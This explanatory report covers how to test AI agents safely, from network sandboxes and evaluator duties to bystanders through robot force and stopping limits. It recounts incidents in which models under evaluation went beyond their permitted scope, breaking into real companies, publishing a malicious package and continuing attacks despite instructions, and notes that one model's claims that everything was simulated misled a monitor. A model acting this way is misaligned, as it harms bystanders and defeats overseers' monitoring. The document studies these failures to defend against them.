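**Stand-ins can replace real maintainers.** A cyber range can include its own copy of a code-hosting site, with a maintainer played by software or by a person who has agreed to receive manipulative messages. Actors will be more convincing but are hard to provide for many runs. If all 122 runs had lasted 34 hours, someone would have had to be on call for more than 4,000 hours. A team could simulate the maintainer in most runs and use actors in a small sample, to check whether the agents behave differently with them. The actors are participants, so the team owes them the usual consent process and debriefing.

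By default, the agent's instructions should forbid it to write to, publish to or attack anything outside a stated list. This takes almost no effort and probably helps. When Järviniemi and colleagues added 16 pieces of information to the agent's summary of its earlier work, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test, Mythos 5 kept attacking in every run they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. A ban in the original instructions, where such limits normally appear, might work better than one in a summary. But three in 25 is far too many when the target is a real person, so evaluators also need network controls that make the contact impossible. AISI (2026) now also holds that the environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

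**The people affected should be told**, because they may not find out otherwise. After Anthropic's tests reached three outside organisations, two of those it managed to contact had noticed nothing, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. Someone who may have run a harmful file needs to hear within hours, even if the investigation has barely begun. The notice should explain that the original sender was an AI system under test, list the accounts and files involved, say what to check or delete, and name a person to call. It should come through a channel the recipient can verify, because a stranger's claim that a government AI tried to trick them sounds like another scam.

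US agencies published voluntary practices for incidents of this kind in October 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the reporting stage covers government agencies and the public. That is useful, but if a public report leaves out names, a maintainer may not realise that it is about him.

**Testers should remove what the test left behind.** They should save a copy as evidence, then quickly take down the code, accounts, messages and files, because others can find them. In the AISI incident, one agent left an account and instructions online, and agents in other runs found and used them. The same agent had put a malicious installer into 145 repositories. The testers should do the cleanup themselves or pay for it, unlike in the Linux case, where the kernel developers did much of the checking.

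**Researchers should repair even small harms.** AISI found no real-world harm, but a maintainer and at least one other person spent time dealing with an attack that a public body had set in motion. AISI could pay them for that time or donate to the project at little cost. The person who warned about the code was right, but the agent publicly contradicted the warning under two names. AISI should offer to confirm publicly that the warning was accurate, and do so only if the person agrees, because some people would rather not have their name connected with the incident.

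## What must a test environment keep in, and how is that checked?

Most of testers' duties to bystanders arise after an agent has already reached them. A sandbox, an isolated environment for running a test, should keep the agent's effects inside so that they don't reach bystanders. In *AI Sandboxes*, Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) expect a sandbox to isolate the system and also to let researchers watch it, intervene and keep evidence of what happened.

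### What a software sandbox limits

Suppose a team wants to test whether fraudsters can trick an AI agent that pays a small shop's invoices. The agent needs a computer to run on, the shop's records, an email account and a way to send money. A mistake could have effects outside the test through any of these, so the team has to limit each one and check that the limit works.

| What the sandbox limits | In the invoice test | A check before the run |
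|---|---|---|
| Computing | The agent runs on a virtual machine with a cap on memory and processor time | Try to read or change something on the host computer from inside |
| Files | The agent can open a copy of the shop's records and nothing else | Request a file outside the copy and confirm that the request fails |
| Network | The agent can contact the model's developer and nobody else | From every machine in the sandbox, try to reach a server that the team runs outside |
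| Credentials | The agent holds passwords for test accounts only | Search files and settings for real passwords and keys |
| Effects on outside services | Emails and payments go to substitutes inside the sandbox | Send a test email and payment and confirm that neither reaches a real provider |

Teams usually run test programs inside a container or a virtual machine. A container separates programs on the same computer, but they all share the core of one operating system, so a flaw in that core can let a program escape. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer with its own operating system. It is generally harder to escape from, but it needs more memory and starts more slowly.

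Network isolation is easy to get wrong because a sandbox often contains several machines. Blocking the agent's own machine achieves little if the agent can work through another one that still has an outside connection. Before testing whether the sandbox can reach an outside server, the team should confirm that an ordinary computer can reach it, as a control. Otherwise, the connection might fail only because the server is switched off.

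A test environment usually has to keep one connection open, because the model runs on its developer's computers. This is one reason credentials such as passwords and digital keys matter. A real key left in a settings file may let the agent use that connection for something nobody intended.

### Substitutes for actions that last

The simplest way to run the invoice test without paying a real fraudster is to use a simulated tool, a small program that accepts the payment order and reports that the payment went through but moves no money. Simulated tools are practical for thousands of runs, but a crude one can reveal that the situation is a test. If the simulated bank approves a payment larger than the balance, the agent may start to behave as it would in an obvious exercise.

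A copied service is closer to the real one. The team installs its own mail server or web shop inside the sandbox, so an email to any address goes to a mailbox the team controls. But copies go out of date and leave out most of the internet, so an agent may fail only because the page it needs is missing.

Testers can also use dummy accounts and dummy money. Payment companies offer test modes with card numbers that never charge anyone. But a dummy account on a live social network can still post in public or message strangers, so it protects the testers' own data better than it protects other people.

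A snapshot is a complete copy of a machine at one moment. If a team restores it after each run, an agent can actually delete a database a hundred times, and every run still starts from the same state. Restoring a snapshot also erases any logs stored on the machine, so the team should keep its logs elsewhere.

In a dry run, software lists what a command would do without carrying it out. This works well for a single drastic step, such as a bulk deletion, but less well for long tasks, because later steps often depend on the real results of earlier ones.

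### The break-ins during tests at Irregular

In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that a test environment it had believed to be offline was connected to the internet. Irregular, a security company that tests models for several AI developers, had built it. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and must break into another machine to find hidden text called the flag. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that the environment was a simulation without internet access. The two companies had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and neither had noticed.

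Anthropic began looking on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test and into the AI platform Hugging Face. It reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its model Claude could have got online, and by the next day it had found three incidents, in six runs. In each one, something about the scenario itself also helped to lead the model astray:

- Irregular had given a fictional company a name that matched a real website's address. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble with the simulated target and attacked the real company instead. It got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data.
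- A document in another scenario told the fictional company's staff to install a software package that did not exist. Mythos 5 published a malicious package under that name in the real public registry, where programmers download software components. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.
- In the third scenario, the target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. An internal research model went looking for it, scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into an unrelated company's system.

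Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to end the task with a command, which failed because of another misconfiguration. During the run, the model tried to give up seven more times and also broke into an outsider's machine.

None of these models had to break out of the sandbox, because the connection was already open. A proper connection test before the first run would probably have found the fault. Anthropic also says that live monitoring and closer reading of transcripts and network logs could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

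The matching company name was a separate mistake. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the firm normally checks fictional names against existing companies and websites but missed this little-known address. Someone can also register a name after the scenario is written, so Irregular now wants to repeat the check before each run. Addresses ending in .test or .example would be safer, because internet standards reserve them so that nobody can register them, but a model may recognise them as artificial. If the team needs a realistic address, it can register one itself, so that stray traffic reaches its own server.

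Other developers had used Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) reported that its models, which had also been wrongly told they were offline, had exploited a real website whose address matched the fictional target's. According to The Record, Meta disclosed that one of its models had breached a company during an Irregular evaluation. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* also names Google.

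Irregular maintains that all these disclosures concern one underlying issue and are not materially separate incidents. Woodward, a critic quoted by The Record, objected that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". That is right with regard to the victims, since the database and the software package affected different people. The common cause is more worrying for anyone trying to prevent a repeat, because mistakes at one supplier exposed outsiders to models from as many as four developers.

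Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run its evaluations before a release. Bloomberg reports that its chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, and said the fix was straightforward and took less than a day. But the January run used the same route to the internet as one of the later ones, so the fault had probably gone unnoticed for about six months. A few hours of checking before each evaluation would have been a small burden by comparison.

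A commentary in SC Media suggests every evaluation should leave a "receipt", a record of the configuration it used. If somebody discovers a faulty setting months later, the evaluator can look up which runs it affected. Anthropic had to search its transcripts instead, and its first search missed a quarter of the known incidents.

### Anthropic's rules for evaluators

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, concedes that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which it also follows itself. An evaluator should:

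1. Run the test in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. The only outside connection goes to the model, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox.
2. Verify this configuration before every evaluation.
3. Have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by analysing the configuration and then by trying to get out. The model has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise it closely, with no internet connection and ideally with a second sandbox around the first.
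4. Confirm that the task is solvable in principle, because agents often look for other routes when the intended one is blocked.
5. State in the prompt which targets, actions and parts of the network are in and out of scope. These boundaries should be instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access").
6. Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic while it works. If the model leaves the permitted scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

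When a test needs internet access, Anthropic and the evaluator first try to establish whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

The rule about wording is sensible because an instruction still applies if the sandbox leaks, while a claim that the sandbox is sealed becomes false and may lead a model to treat a real website as part of the exercise. Anthropic tested the effect of explicit limits by replaying parts of the incidents with changed text. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of unmodified replays. The rate fell to 23% when the researchers added a notice from the company's system that access was not permitted, and to zero with a firm note from the operator.

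Instructions become less effective as a run continues, though. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the researchers reminded it of its scope immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came between the reminder and the action. These replays began partway through runs in which the model was already misbehaving, so a boundary stated at the outset may work better. Still, some of the runs lasted more than a day, and repeating the boundary would take almost no effort.

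Anthropic at first attributed the break-ins mainly to the set-up. It later concluded that the models had also explained away good evidence that the systems were real. Better wording would probably have helped, but evaluators can't rely on it.

A team should also keep checking that the target is reachable during the run, because a task that is solvable at the start can become impossible. The research model's target worked for 24 hours and then disappeared, and Opus 4.6 broke its own target. The team should give the agent a working way to quit. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run and allowed the model to end an impossible task without penalty, it quit every time within four turns of finding the target gone.

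Monitoring is harder. Irregular points out that a hacking test is full of suspicious activity, most of it legitimate, so ordinary security software raises alarms constantly. Monitors that read the model's reasoning can also be misled by it. One of Anthropic's after-the-fact monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model kept writing that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. Anthropic's newer live monitors reliably caught the behaviour when the company tested them on the incidents.

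In a sealed sandbox, at least part of the monitoring can be simple. Any traffic to an address that isn't on the permitted list is a fault, and software can end the run without judging why the model sent it.

The rules overlap on purpose. If the sandbox, the instructions and the monitor each failed independently one time in ten, all three would fail together one time in a thousand. At Irregular the failures were probably not independent, because people who are sure that a test is offline see little reason to forbid internet use or to watch for it. One mistaken belief can weaken every layer, so it would help if someone who had not built the environment checked the connection.

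### Other guidance

The UK AI Security Institute's open-source sandboxing toolkit, released in 2025, distinguishes three kinds of isolation in a test environment: which tools the model can use, how well the sandbox separates it from the host computer, and what it can reach over the network. A team can choose strong isolation for dangerous tests and lighter isolation for the rest. These categories also help two organisations agree on what they mean by a sealed test, which Anthropic and Irregular failed to do. But a description of the intended isolation would not have revealed that Irregular's network was open. After agents that had deliberately been given internet access attacked outsiders in the institute's own July tests, it announced solvability checks and live blocking similar to Anthropic's.

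Unrestricted network access was a known risk well before AI agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) listed it in its 2017 guide to container security and advised organisations to control outgoing traffic. That guide was written for ordinary business software, which does not switch to another target when its task fails.

In August 2026 OpenAI promised to review its approach to outside testing, including isolation, credentials, monitoring and stop conditions. Irregular plans a white paper on running cyber evaluations safely. Both efforts concentrate on high-risk or cyber tests, and Anthropic's practices for partners apply to cyber-related evaluations. This scope may be too narrow, because agents have also targeted a real website during a different kind of test. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three events in October 2026, while the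 company Trajectory Labs was testing whether models behave as intended. Agents probed Epoch's website and impersonated staff, but they accessed no private data.

### What six runs in 141,006 can tell

The six affected runs in Anthropic's first review give a rate of

$$p=\frac{6}{141{,}006}\approx 0.0000426,$$

or about 4 in 100,000. That sounds negligible, but evaluators repeat their tests many times. If every run independently carried this risk, the chance of at least one affected run among *n* would be

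$$P(\text{at least one})=1-(1-p)^{n}.$$

| Number of runs | Chance of at least one affected run |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 35% |
| 50,000 | 88% |
| 100,000 | 99% |

Irregular runs at least thousands of simulations before a typical release, so the second row is plausible. The rate is also uncertain because it is based on only six cases. Even if the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the true rate would be about 1.6 to 9.3 in 100,000, and the 35% could be anywhere from 14% to 60%.

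However, the runs were not independent. Four of the six came from the same evaluation and attacked the same company, because they had the same matching name and the same open connection. If affected runs always came in groups of four and the average rate stayed the same, the chance of any break-in during 10,000 runs would fall from 35% to about 10%, but a team that had one break-in would have four.

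The rate also depends heavily on which runs one counts. Anthropic's 141,006 runs came from many evaluations and were those in which Claude could have got online. The fourth incident lay outside that group, so it would be wrong to include it in the rate as a seventh affected run. Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, many of which had nothing to do with hacking, and found no further case as serious. Seven runs in 481 million is about 1.5 in 100 million, which would make the risk look almost three thousand times smaller without making any test safer. Irregular's figure is fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. At exactly that rate, 10,000 simulations would have a 63% chance of including at least one affected run.

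Other evaluators can't use these rates to predict their own. In a fully sealed sandbox, this kind of break-in can't happen unless the model defeats the isolation. In one with an open connection, an expired target and a fictional company that has a real namesake, it could happen far more often than 4 times in 100,000. The rate also changes with the model. The calculation mainly shows that a thousand uneventful runs are poor evidence of a safe set-up, because at the rate Anthropic found, a team would have a 96% chance of seeing nothing wrong in that many runs.

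### Evidence as strong as its weakest dimension

An environment has to support the conclusions that researchers draw from it as well as contain the test. Singh and colleagues propose a rule for deciding how much it supports. They grade a sandbox on fifteen dimensions, such as how closely it resembles the real setting, how well it contains harm, and whether others can reproduce the result. For a given claim *D*, they pick out the dimensions that the claim cannot do without, Rel(*D*), and take the lowest grade among them:

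$$E(D)=\min_{d\in \mathrm{Rel}(D)} e(d)$$

Here *e(d)* is the grade for one dimension (absent, weak, moderate or strong), and *E(D)* is how strongly the evidence supports the claim. *E(D)* rises only when the weakest dimension improves.

WebArena and ToolSandbox are two sets of test tasks that use copied websites and simulated tools. If an agent does well on them, the results support the conclusion that it can complete these tasks with simulated tools. Under the rule, they give no support for the conclusion that it is safe to let the agent use a customer's real accounts. The tests are good at recording what the agent did and repeating it exactly, but they are weak on containment and deliberate attacks, and they involve no real consequences.

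More realism doesn't always make the evidence stronger. Singh and colleagues also consider attack-detection software tested at a working miniature water-treatment plant. The plant gets strong grades on six dimensions, but the evidence that the software would protect another plant is still weak, because the tests used only one plant and a fixed set of attacks.

The overall grade depends on which dimensions count as necessary. Singh and colleagues take them from an industry standard where one applies, but they found none for AI agents with tools and used their own analysis of likely threats. Another team could choose different dimensions and reach a different grade. The overall grade is also just the lowest one, so it doesn't show whether a sandbox has one weak dimension or five. The paper acknowledges that earlier work on the credibility of simulations considered a single combined grade and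 rejected it in favour of separate scores. It seems best to publish the separate grades and use the lowest as a warning against overclaiming.

The rule should not be applied to layers of protection. A claim fails if any part it needs is missing, but a second barrier can stop an agent that has passed the first. For example, a sealed network can still contain an agent that a weak monitor fails to detect.

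### Realism against confinement

Irregular argues that hacking tests sometimes need controlled internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet. Bloomberg reports that the UK AI Security Institute has made a similar argument. A model that performs poorly in a test sealed off from the internet may be much more capable once it can look things up and download tools. If its developer relies on the sealed result and releases it with too few safeguards, the people hurt will include bystanders.

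How much a sealed test understates an agent's abilities depends on what the agent needs from the internet. If it needs common tools or manuals, the team can put copies in the sandbox. If it needs current information, a filter can pass requests to a short list of websites. This poses some risk, because even a request to read a page can send data out or trigger an action on the website. If it needs people or live services to attack, the team should build stand-ins.

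A team can also measure how much sealing the environment lowers a model's score. It might give the model the same 100 tasks twice, once in a sealed sandbox with copied tools and once with filtered access. If the model solves 40 tasks in the sandbox and 42 with access, the difference could easily be chance, and the sealed test is good enough. If it solves 40 in the sandbox and 70 with access, the copies leave out something important. The team can then add what is missing or report the sealed result as a lower limit on what the model can do.

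Sealed tests can also make a model look more willing to cause harm than it would be in real life. Anthropic recreated elements of the summer's incidents in a simulation, using a task that had no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31%. In every harmful run, the model correctly treated something about the situation as fake, so Anthropic is unsure how far the rates apply outside the simulation.

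Tests of what a model can do should start in a sealed sandbox with good copies of outside systems. Anyone who wants to open the sandbox should have to show that using copies changes the result and that the result would affect a real decision, such as whether to release the model. If the sandbox is opened, the connection should reach only listed addresses and close automatically if the monitor stops working.

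## How are robots and laboratory machines tested safely?

A robot arm controlled by an agent can hit the person next to it even on a sealed network, so testers also have to limit the machine's force, speed and range of movement. Engineers developed most of the methods for testing machines safely long before anyone connected a language model to a robot. They start with tests that cannot hurt anyone, and bring in real machinery, and later people, only once they have evidence that the protections work.

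### From simulation to people

Suppose a team wants to know whether attackers can trick an AI agent that runs a small laboratory. The agent directs a robot arm that moves tubes between a rack and a centrifuge. A centrifuge separates samples by spinning them fast. The team would usually work through four stages.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it misses | What to show before moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
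| Simulation | Dangerous plans, steps in the wrong order, rare combinations of events | Friction, wear, sensor noise, and anything the modeller left out | The planned limits block every dangerous movement in the scenarios, including ones with faults |
| Real controller, simulated machine | Delays, wiring and software faults, failure to stop when a signal disappears | Bending, slipping and breakage, because the machine is still a model | Every fault the team introduces leads to a stop within the required time |
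| Real machine at low power in an enclosure | Actual stopping distances, contact forces, dropped objects | Behaviour at full speed, and how people behave around the machine | Measured forces and distances stay within the limits with the heaviest load, and every stop button works |
| Supervised work near people | Confusion, impatience, people reaching into the wrong place | Rare accidents, and people unlike those in the test | Before unsupervised use: a long enough record, with an explanation for every unexpected movement |

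Red teamers in a security study are trying to make the agent misbehave, so researchers can't require good behavior before moving to the next stage. They have to show that the protections hold even when the agent misbehaves. The simplest way is to bypass the agent and send the machine the worst commands they can think of. If the machine stays within its limits, it matters much less what an attacker persuades the agent to do.

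Engineers call the second stage hardware in the loop. They connect the real controller, the box that drives the arm's motors, to a computer that calculates how the arm would move and sends back the signals its sensors would produce. The test runs in real time, which is important for language models because many simulations pause while the model works out its next step, whereas a real arm and the people near it keep moving. A command that was safe when the agent received the camera picture may be dangerous three seconds later. The team can also disconnect a camera or freeze the agent halfway through a movement, tests it would not want to run first on a real arm.

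Running the real machine slowly gives people time to react. Under one set of laboratory rules at the University of Illinois, anyone who runs new code must watch the robot with a hand on the emergency stop. But a slow test shows little about how the robot stops at full speed. If the brakes slow the arm at a constant rate, doubling its speed quadruples the stopping distance, so the team has to raise the speed in steps and measure the distance again each time.

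The team also has to go back a stage when it changes something important. A heavier gripper, for example, changes the forces and stopping distances. A new language model invalidates what the team learned earlier about the agent's plans, though it doesn't affect the forces and stopping distances if the protections are independent of it.

### The gap between simulation and reality

OpenAI measured the gap between simulated and real performance in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018). The researchers trained a control program entirely in simulation to turn a block in the fingers of a robot hand. They counted how many target positions the hand reached in a row, up to 50. The simulated hand averaged about 43 and the real one about 19. Half of the real trials ended at 13 or fewer.

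That was after the researchers had randomly varied friction, weights and other properties during training so that the program would not depend on one version of the physics. A program trained without this variation averaged about one success on the real hand.

The study is old and measured skill rather than safety, but the same errors affect safety tests. A gripper that never drops a glass tube in simulation may drop a real one that is wet. Simulation can also make a robot look more dangerous than it is, if the real arm is too clumsy to carry out a harmful plan that worked on a screen. But harmful plans can also work on a real machine, as they did in Sun and Zhang's five real-arm runs.

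A robot's surroundings can cause trouble even when the physics is right. In Project Fetch, a robot-dog experiment, the team with Claude trained its detection program to recognise a green ball. The program worked in testing, but according to Anthropic the robot at first had trouble when the ball was on green artificial grass. A safety program that recognises hands could have the same problem with a hand in a blue laboratory glove. Tests should therefore include the gloves, lighting and clutter of the actual room.

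### Protections that do not depend on the AI

Barez (2026) argues in *AI robots can go rogue* that robots need safety layers that work even when the AI is wrong, such as zones around people that an arm cannot enter and a physical emergency brake. Factories already have many of these protections. The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the whole application, including the tool on the arm, the objects it handles and the space around it.

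A robot arm that is safe holding a sponge may be deadly holding a scalpel. OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, notes in its technical manual that robots usually work with other equipment, such as conveyors and welding or cutting machines, which can also injure people.

A modern robot arm has safety functions that monitor its speed, force and position separately from the program that plans its movements. According to the *Safety Functions Table* in a Universal Robots manual, the arm stops and loses drive power if it exceeds a safety limit or the system detects a fault in a safety function. Texas Instruments (2022) explains that the earlier edition of ISO 10218, a robot safety standard, required a design in which no single fault could disable a safety function.

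Ordinary software doesn't meet that requirement. Aerotech's *Safe Torque Off Input (STO)* warns customers to ignore the company's software-controlled stop when they assess a system's safety, because that software has no safety rating. Instructing a language model to keep the arm below a certain speed is an even weaker safeguard. It may be useful, but a team's safety plan shouldn't rely on it.

A fence limits a robot's reach without any electronics, although its door needs a switch that stops the robot when someone opens it. A strong enough fence keeps the arm inside even if nobody predicted its movement. Barez thinks cages cannot solve the safety problem for AI robots, because nobody can predict what they will do. That is a good argument about homes and hospitals, where the robot has to share a room with people, but it applies much less to a fenced test.

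Robots usually have two kinds of stop. A protective stop happens automatically, for example when a scanner detects a person, and the robot may continue once the person has left. A person triggers an emergency stop when something has gone wrong, and it should override everything else. The University of Illinois' *Robotics Safety* says the main controls should be outside the dangerous area but in clear view of the robot. Standard Bots' *Safety* describes an arm with an emergency stop button that slows the arm, cuts power to its motors and applies the brakes. The button stays down until someone twists it, so the robot can't restart by itself.

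Cutting the power immediately is not always the best way to stop a robot. RobCo's *Safety Specifications (preliminary)* distinguishes an immediate cut from a controlled stop, in which the robot slows down and loses power after 300 milliseconds. A controlled stop puts less strain on the robot and makes it less likely to throw whatever it is holding, but it depends on the motors working properly.

Some stops protect against a computer crash. Barrett Technology's *WAM Safety Features and Cautions* describes a robot arm that shuts down if its computer or a motor controller stops communicating for more than 16 milliseconds. At one metre per second, the arm moves only 1.6 centimetres in that time. This kind of timer, called a watchdog, will not stop the arm if a working computer keeps sending dangerous commands.

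A machine needs a safe resting state after any stop. Many robot arms have brakes that engage when the power fails, so the arms don't fall on anyone. A four-legged robot may collapse, which is fine on the floor but dangerous on stairs. If an arm has pinned someone against a bench, the brakes will keep them trapped, so the team needs a way to release the arm by hand and should practise using it.

### How hard may a robot touch someone?

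People and robots sometimes have to work too closely together to be separated by a fence. In 2016 ISO published a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, with limits on how hard a robot may press or strike different parts of the body. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporated its guidance.

The pressure limits come from tests on 100 healthy adults at the University of Mainz in Germany. Researchers pressed a flat metal square, 1.4 centimetres on each side with rounded edges, against 29 places on the body and increased the pressure until the volunteer signalled that it was starting to hurt. The specification sets each limit at the 75th percentile of the recorded values, so about three-quarters of the volunteers had already begun to feel pain at or below that pressure. Contact within the limits can therefore hurt, but the limits are meant to keep it near the point where pain begins, well short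 of injury.

The specification sets different limits for two kinds of contact. If the robot traps part of the body, the force lasts, and the limit for the chest is 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms. If the robot bumps into someone who can move away, the force is brief and the limit is twice as high. The doubling did not come from the Mainz tests, which applied pressure slowly. The higher limit does not apply to the face, forehead or skull, and designers must prevent contact with them wherever reasonably practicable.

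Speed has a large effect on a collision because energy depends on its square. Engineers use an effective mass, the part of the robot's weight that acts at the point of contact. For an effective mass *m* of 10 kilograms moving at speed *v*, the energy is

$$E=\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2.$$

A 10-kilogram mass moving at 1 metre per second has ½ × 10 × 1² = 5 joules of kinetic energy. At 0.25 metres per second, the usual upper limit for manual control of an industrial robot with a person nearby, it has ½ × 10 × 0.25² ≈ 0.3 joules. Moving at a quarter of the speed reduces the energy to a sixteenth.

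The 2016 specification also has a simple model for turning speed into force. It treats the chest as a 40-kilogram mass behind a spring with a stiffness *k* of 25,000 newtons per metre. The robot and the person both move in the collision, so the formula uses a combined mass *μ*:

$$\mu=\frac{10\times 40}{10+40}=8\text{ kg},\qquad F=v\sqrt{\mu k}.$$

The peak force is about 450 newtons at 1 metre per second and about 110 newtons at 0.25 metres per second. The limit for a brief blow to the chest is 280 newtons, so by this model the arm could move at up to roughly 0.6 metres per second. The team would still have to measure the force, because the model leaves out the push of the motors, which matters most when the person cannot move away.

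These limits assume fairly healthy adults and blunt surfaces. They would be a poor basis for a study in a care home, where a bump that hurts a 30-year-old could knock an 85-year-old over. They also don't cover what the robot carries. A robot arm can pour boiling water over someone's hand without exceeding any force limit. Using cold water and blunt tools during tests is better than relying on the agent to notice the hand.

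### How far away should people stay?

If contact is unacceptable, the robot has to stop before the person reaches it. Safety standards usually assume that people walk at 1.6 metres per second. If the robot needs 0.5 seconds to stop after a sensor detects someone, that person covers

$$1.6\text{ m/s}\times 0.5\text{ s}=0.8\text{ m}$$

in the meantime. The robot may also be moving towards the person. Suppose it travels at 1 metre per second for the first 0.1 seconds, while the system reacts, and then slows steadily to a halt over the other 0.4 seconds. It moves another 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 metres. The sensor must therefore detect the person at least 1.1 metres away, plus an allowance for sensor errors and for an outstretched arm.

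Slowing the robot reduces the 0.3 metres, but it reduces the 0.8 metres only if the robot also stops more quickly. A cramped laboratory may not have enough room, in which case the team will need a fence or a robot that can touch people without hurting them.

A supervisor with a stop button is a poor substitute for the sensor. If the supervisor takes one second to notice the problem and press the button, the total stopping time rises to 1.5 seconds and the walking distance to 2.4 metres. Supervisors are useful for problems that no sensor detects, but they can't prevent a fast collision at close range.

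### Tests with robots driven by language models

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and their colleagues have tested whether attackers can misuse these robots, and found that safeguards designed for chatbots do not reliably stop a robot from acting dangerously. *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), from the university's GRASP robotics laboratory, and Barez's article both describe this work for a general audience. Neither explains who could get near the robots during the tests or how the researchers could stop the machines. Such details would help other teams much more than another example of a successful attack.

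The group has published more about how to block dangerous plans. In 2025 Zachary Ravichandran and colleagues presented RoboGuard, which checks a robot's plan before the robot carries it out. A separate language model, which the attacker's messages do not reach, turns general safety rules into specific restrictions for the robot's current surroundings. An ordinary program then changes any plan that conflicts with those restrictions. RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot executed under attack from 92% to less than 2.5%.

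RoboGuard is a large improvement, but a failure rate near 2.5% would still mean about one dangerous plan in 40 attempts, so it can't replace a fence. A fenced robot still needs RoboGuard, because the fence can't stop it from pouring water onto electronics inside the enclosure. GRASP Lab recommends explicit rules for the AI, safety checks at several points in the system, and training data about safety. These measures help a robot judge context, which force and speed limits don't account for.

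Project Fetch shows how useful simpler precautions can be. During the study, a robot dog ran at the other team's table. With a speed limit of 0.25 metres per second, it would have travelled 1.25 metres instead of five, and would probably have stopped well short of the table. A low barrier across the room could also have stopped it. Either precaution would probably have spared the organiser the risk of grabbing a moving robot.

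Anthropic's employees also discovered built-in functions during the day, including backflips that startled many people. A team should look for such functions before the test and disable the ones it doesn't need. An agent with access to the full set of commands could find them too.

### The Model Hardware Standard

On 27 August 2026 Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a shared way of connecting AI agents to equipment such as microscopes, robot arms and liquid handlers, which measure out and move small amounts of liquid. Each device has a driver, software that gives the agent simple commands like "get temperature" and "set temperature". The owner describes the device in ordinary language, and the driver produces a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits apply.

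TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* reports that the limits for a robot arm can include speed and angle. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026), an account by a quantum-computing company that tried the standard, says MHS enforces each device's limits, interlocks (switches that prevent operation in an unsafe condition) and emergency stops independently of the model. That is the right design, but it depends on accurate information about the device. If the owner enters the wrong weight for an arm, MHS may enforce an unsafe speed limit. Someone should measure what the machine does at its declared limits before the agent takes over.

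Anthropic's announcement says that Claude's physical reasoning still needs expert oversight, but it sets no general rule for when a person must approve an action, so each laboratory has to decide what that oversight involves. At QuEra, engineers set the scope of the work and reviewed every step. *Model Hardware Standard*, a review of the pilot projects by the consultancy noze, reports that Claude also often paused for confirmation before actions it rated as even slightly risky, which left some experiments idle all night. That caution came from the model, so a different model might not pause.

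By contrast, Automata (2026), which makes laboratory software, corrected a misplaced rack without an operator. Claude proposed a fix through MHS, and the company's scheduling program checked the proposal and carried it out. This is convenient when the tubes are clean, but if they contain something hazardous, a misplaced rack may mean that somebody mixed up the samples, and a person should look before anything moves.

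A separate project at the University of Maryland has a stricter arrangement. Its agent controls equipment for experiments with trapped ions, but no command reaches the hardware without an authorisation code, which a human operator can issue. The code is valid only for that exact command, so it stops working if the agent changes the command after approval.

In the most direct safety test of MHS, at Carnegie Mellon University, researchers created six faults in a set-up with a robot arm, a liquid handler and a plate reader: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any device moved. But even if the researchers had picked the faults at random from everything that could go wrong, six successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).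 A check before starting can also detect all of these faults, and the test did not include a command that was within the limits but wrong for the experiment.

QuEra's results are more extensive but provide less evidence about human safety. Its lasers must stay at an exact frequency, and Claude wrote a program that restores the frequency after a disturbance. The program succeeded in 695 of 700 trials and never reported success when it had failed. It runs without the AI, so the 99.3% success rate doesn't measure how well an agent controls a machine live. Claude did have live control when it tuned the laser's settings, and none of the roughly 12,500 settings it tried made the laser jump to a wrong frequency. QuEra did all this work on a separate test set-up with about $700,000 worth of equipment, and plans to move the recovery program to its working computers next.

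At the biotechnology company Genentech, bubbles in a protein solution disrupted measurements, and Claude treated the errors as a software problem. According to noze, it kept retrying in the same container, which stirred the liquid and made more bubbles, until researchers explained the cause. Every retry was presumably within the machine's limits.

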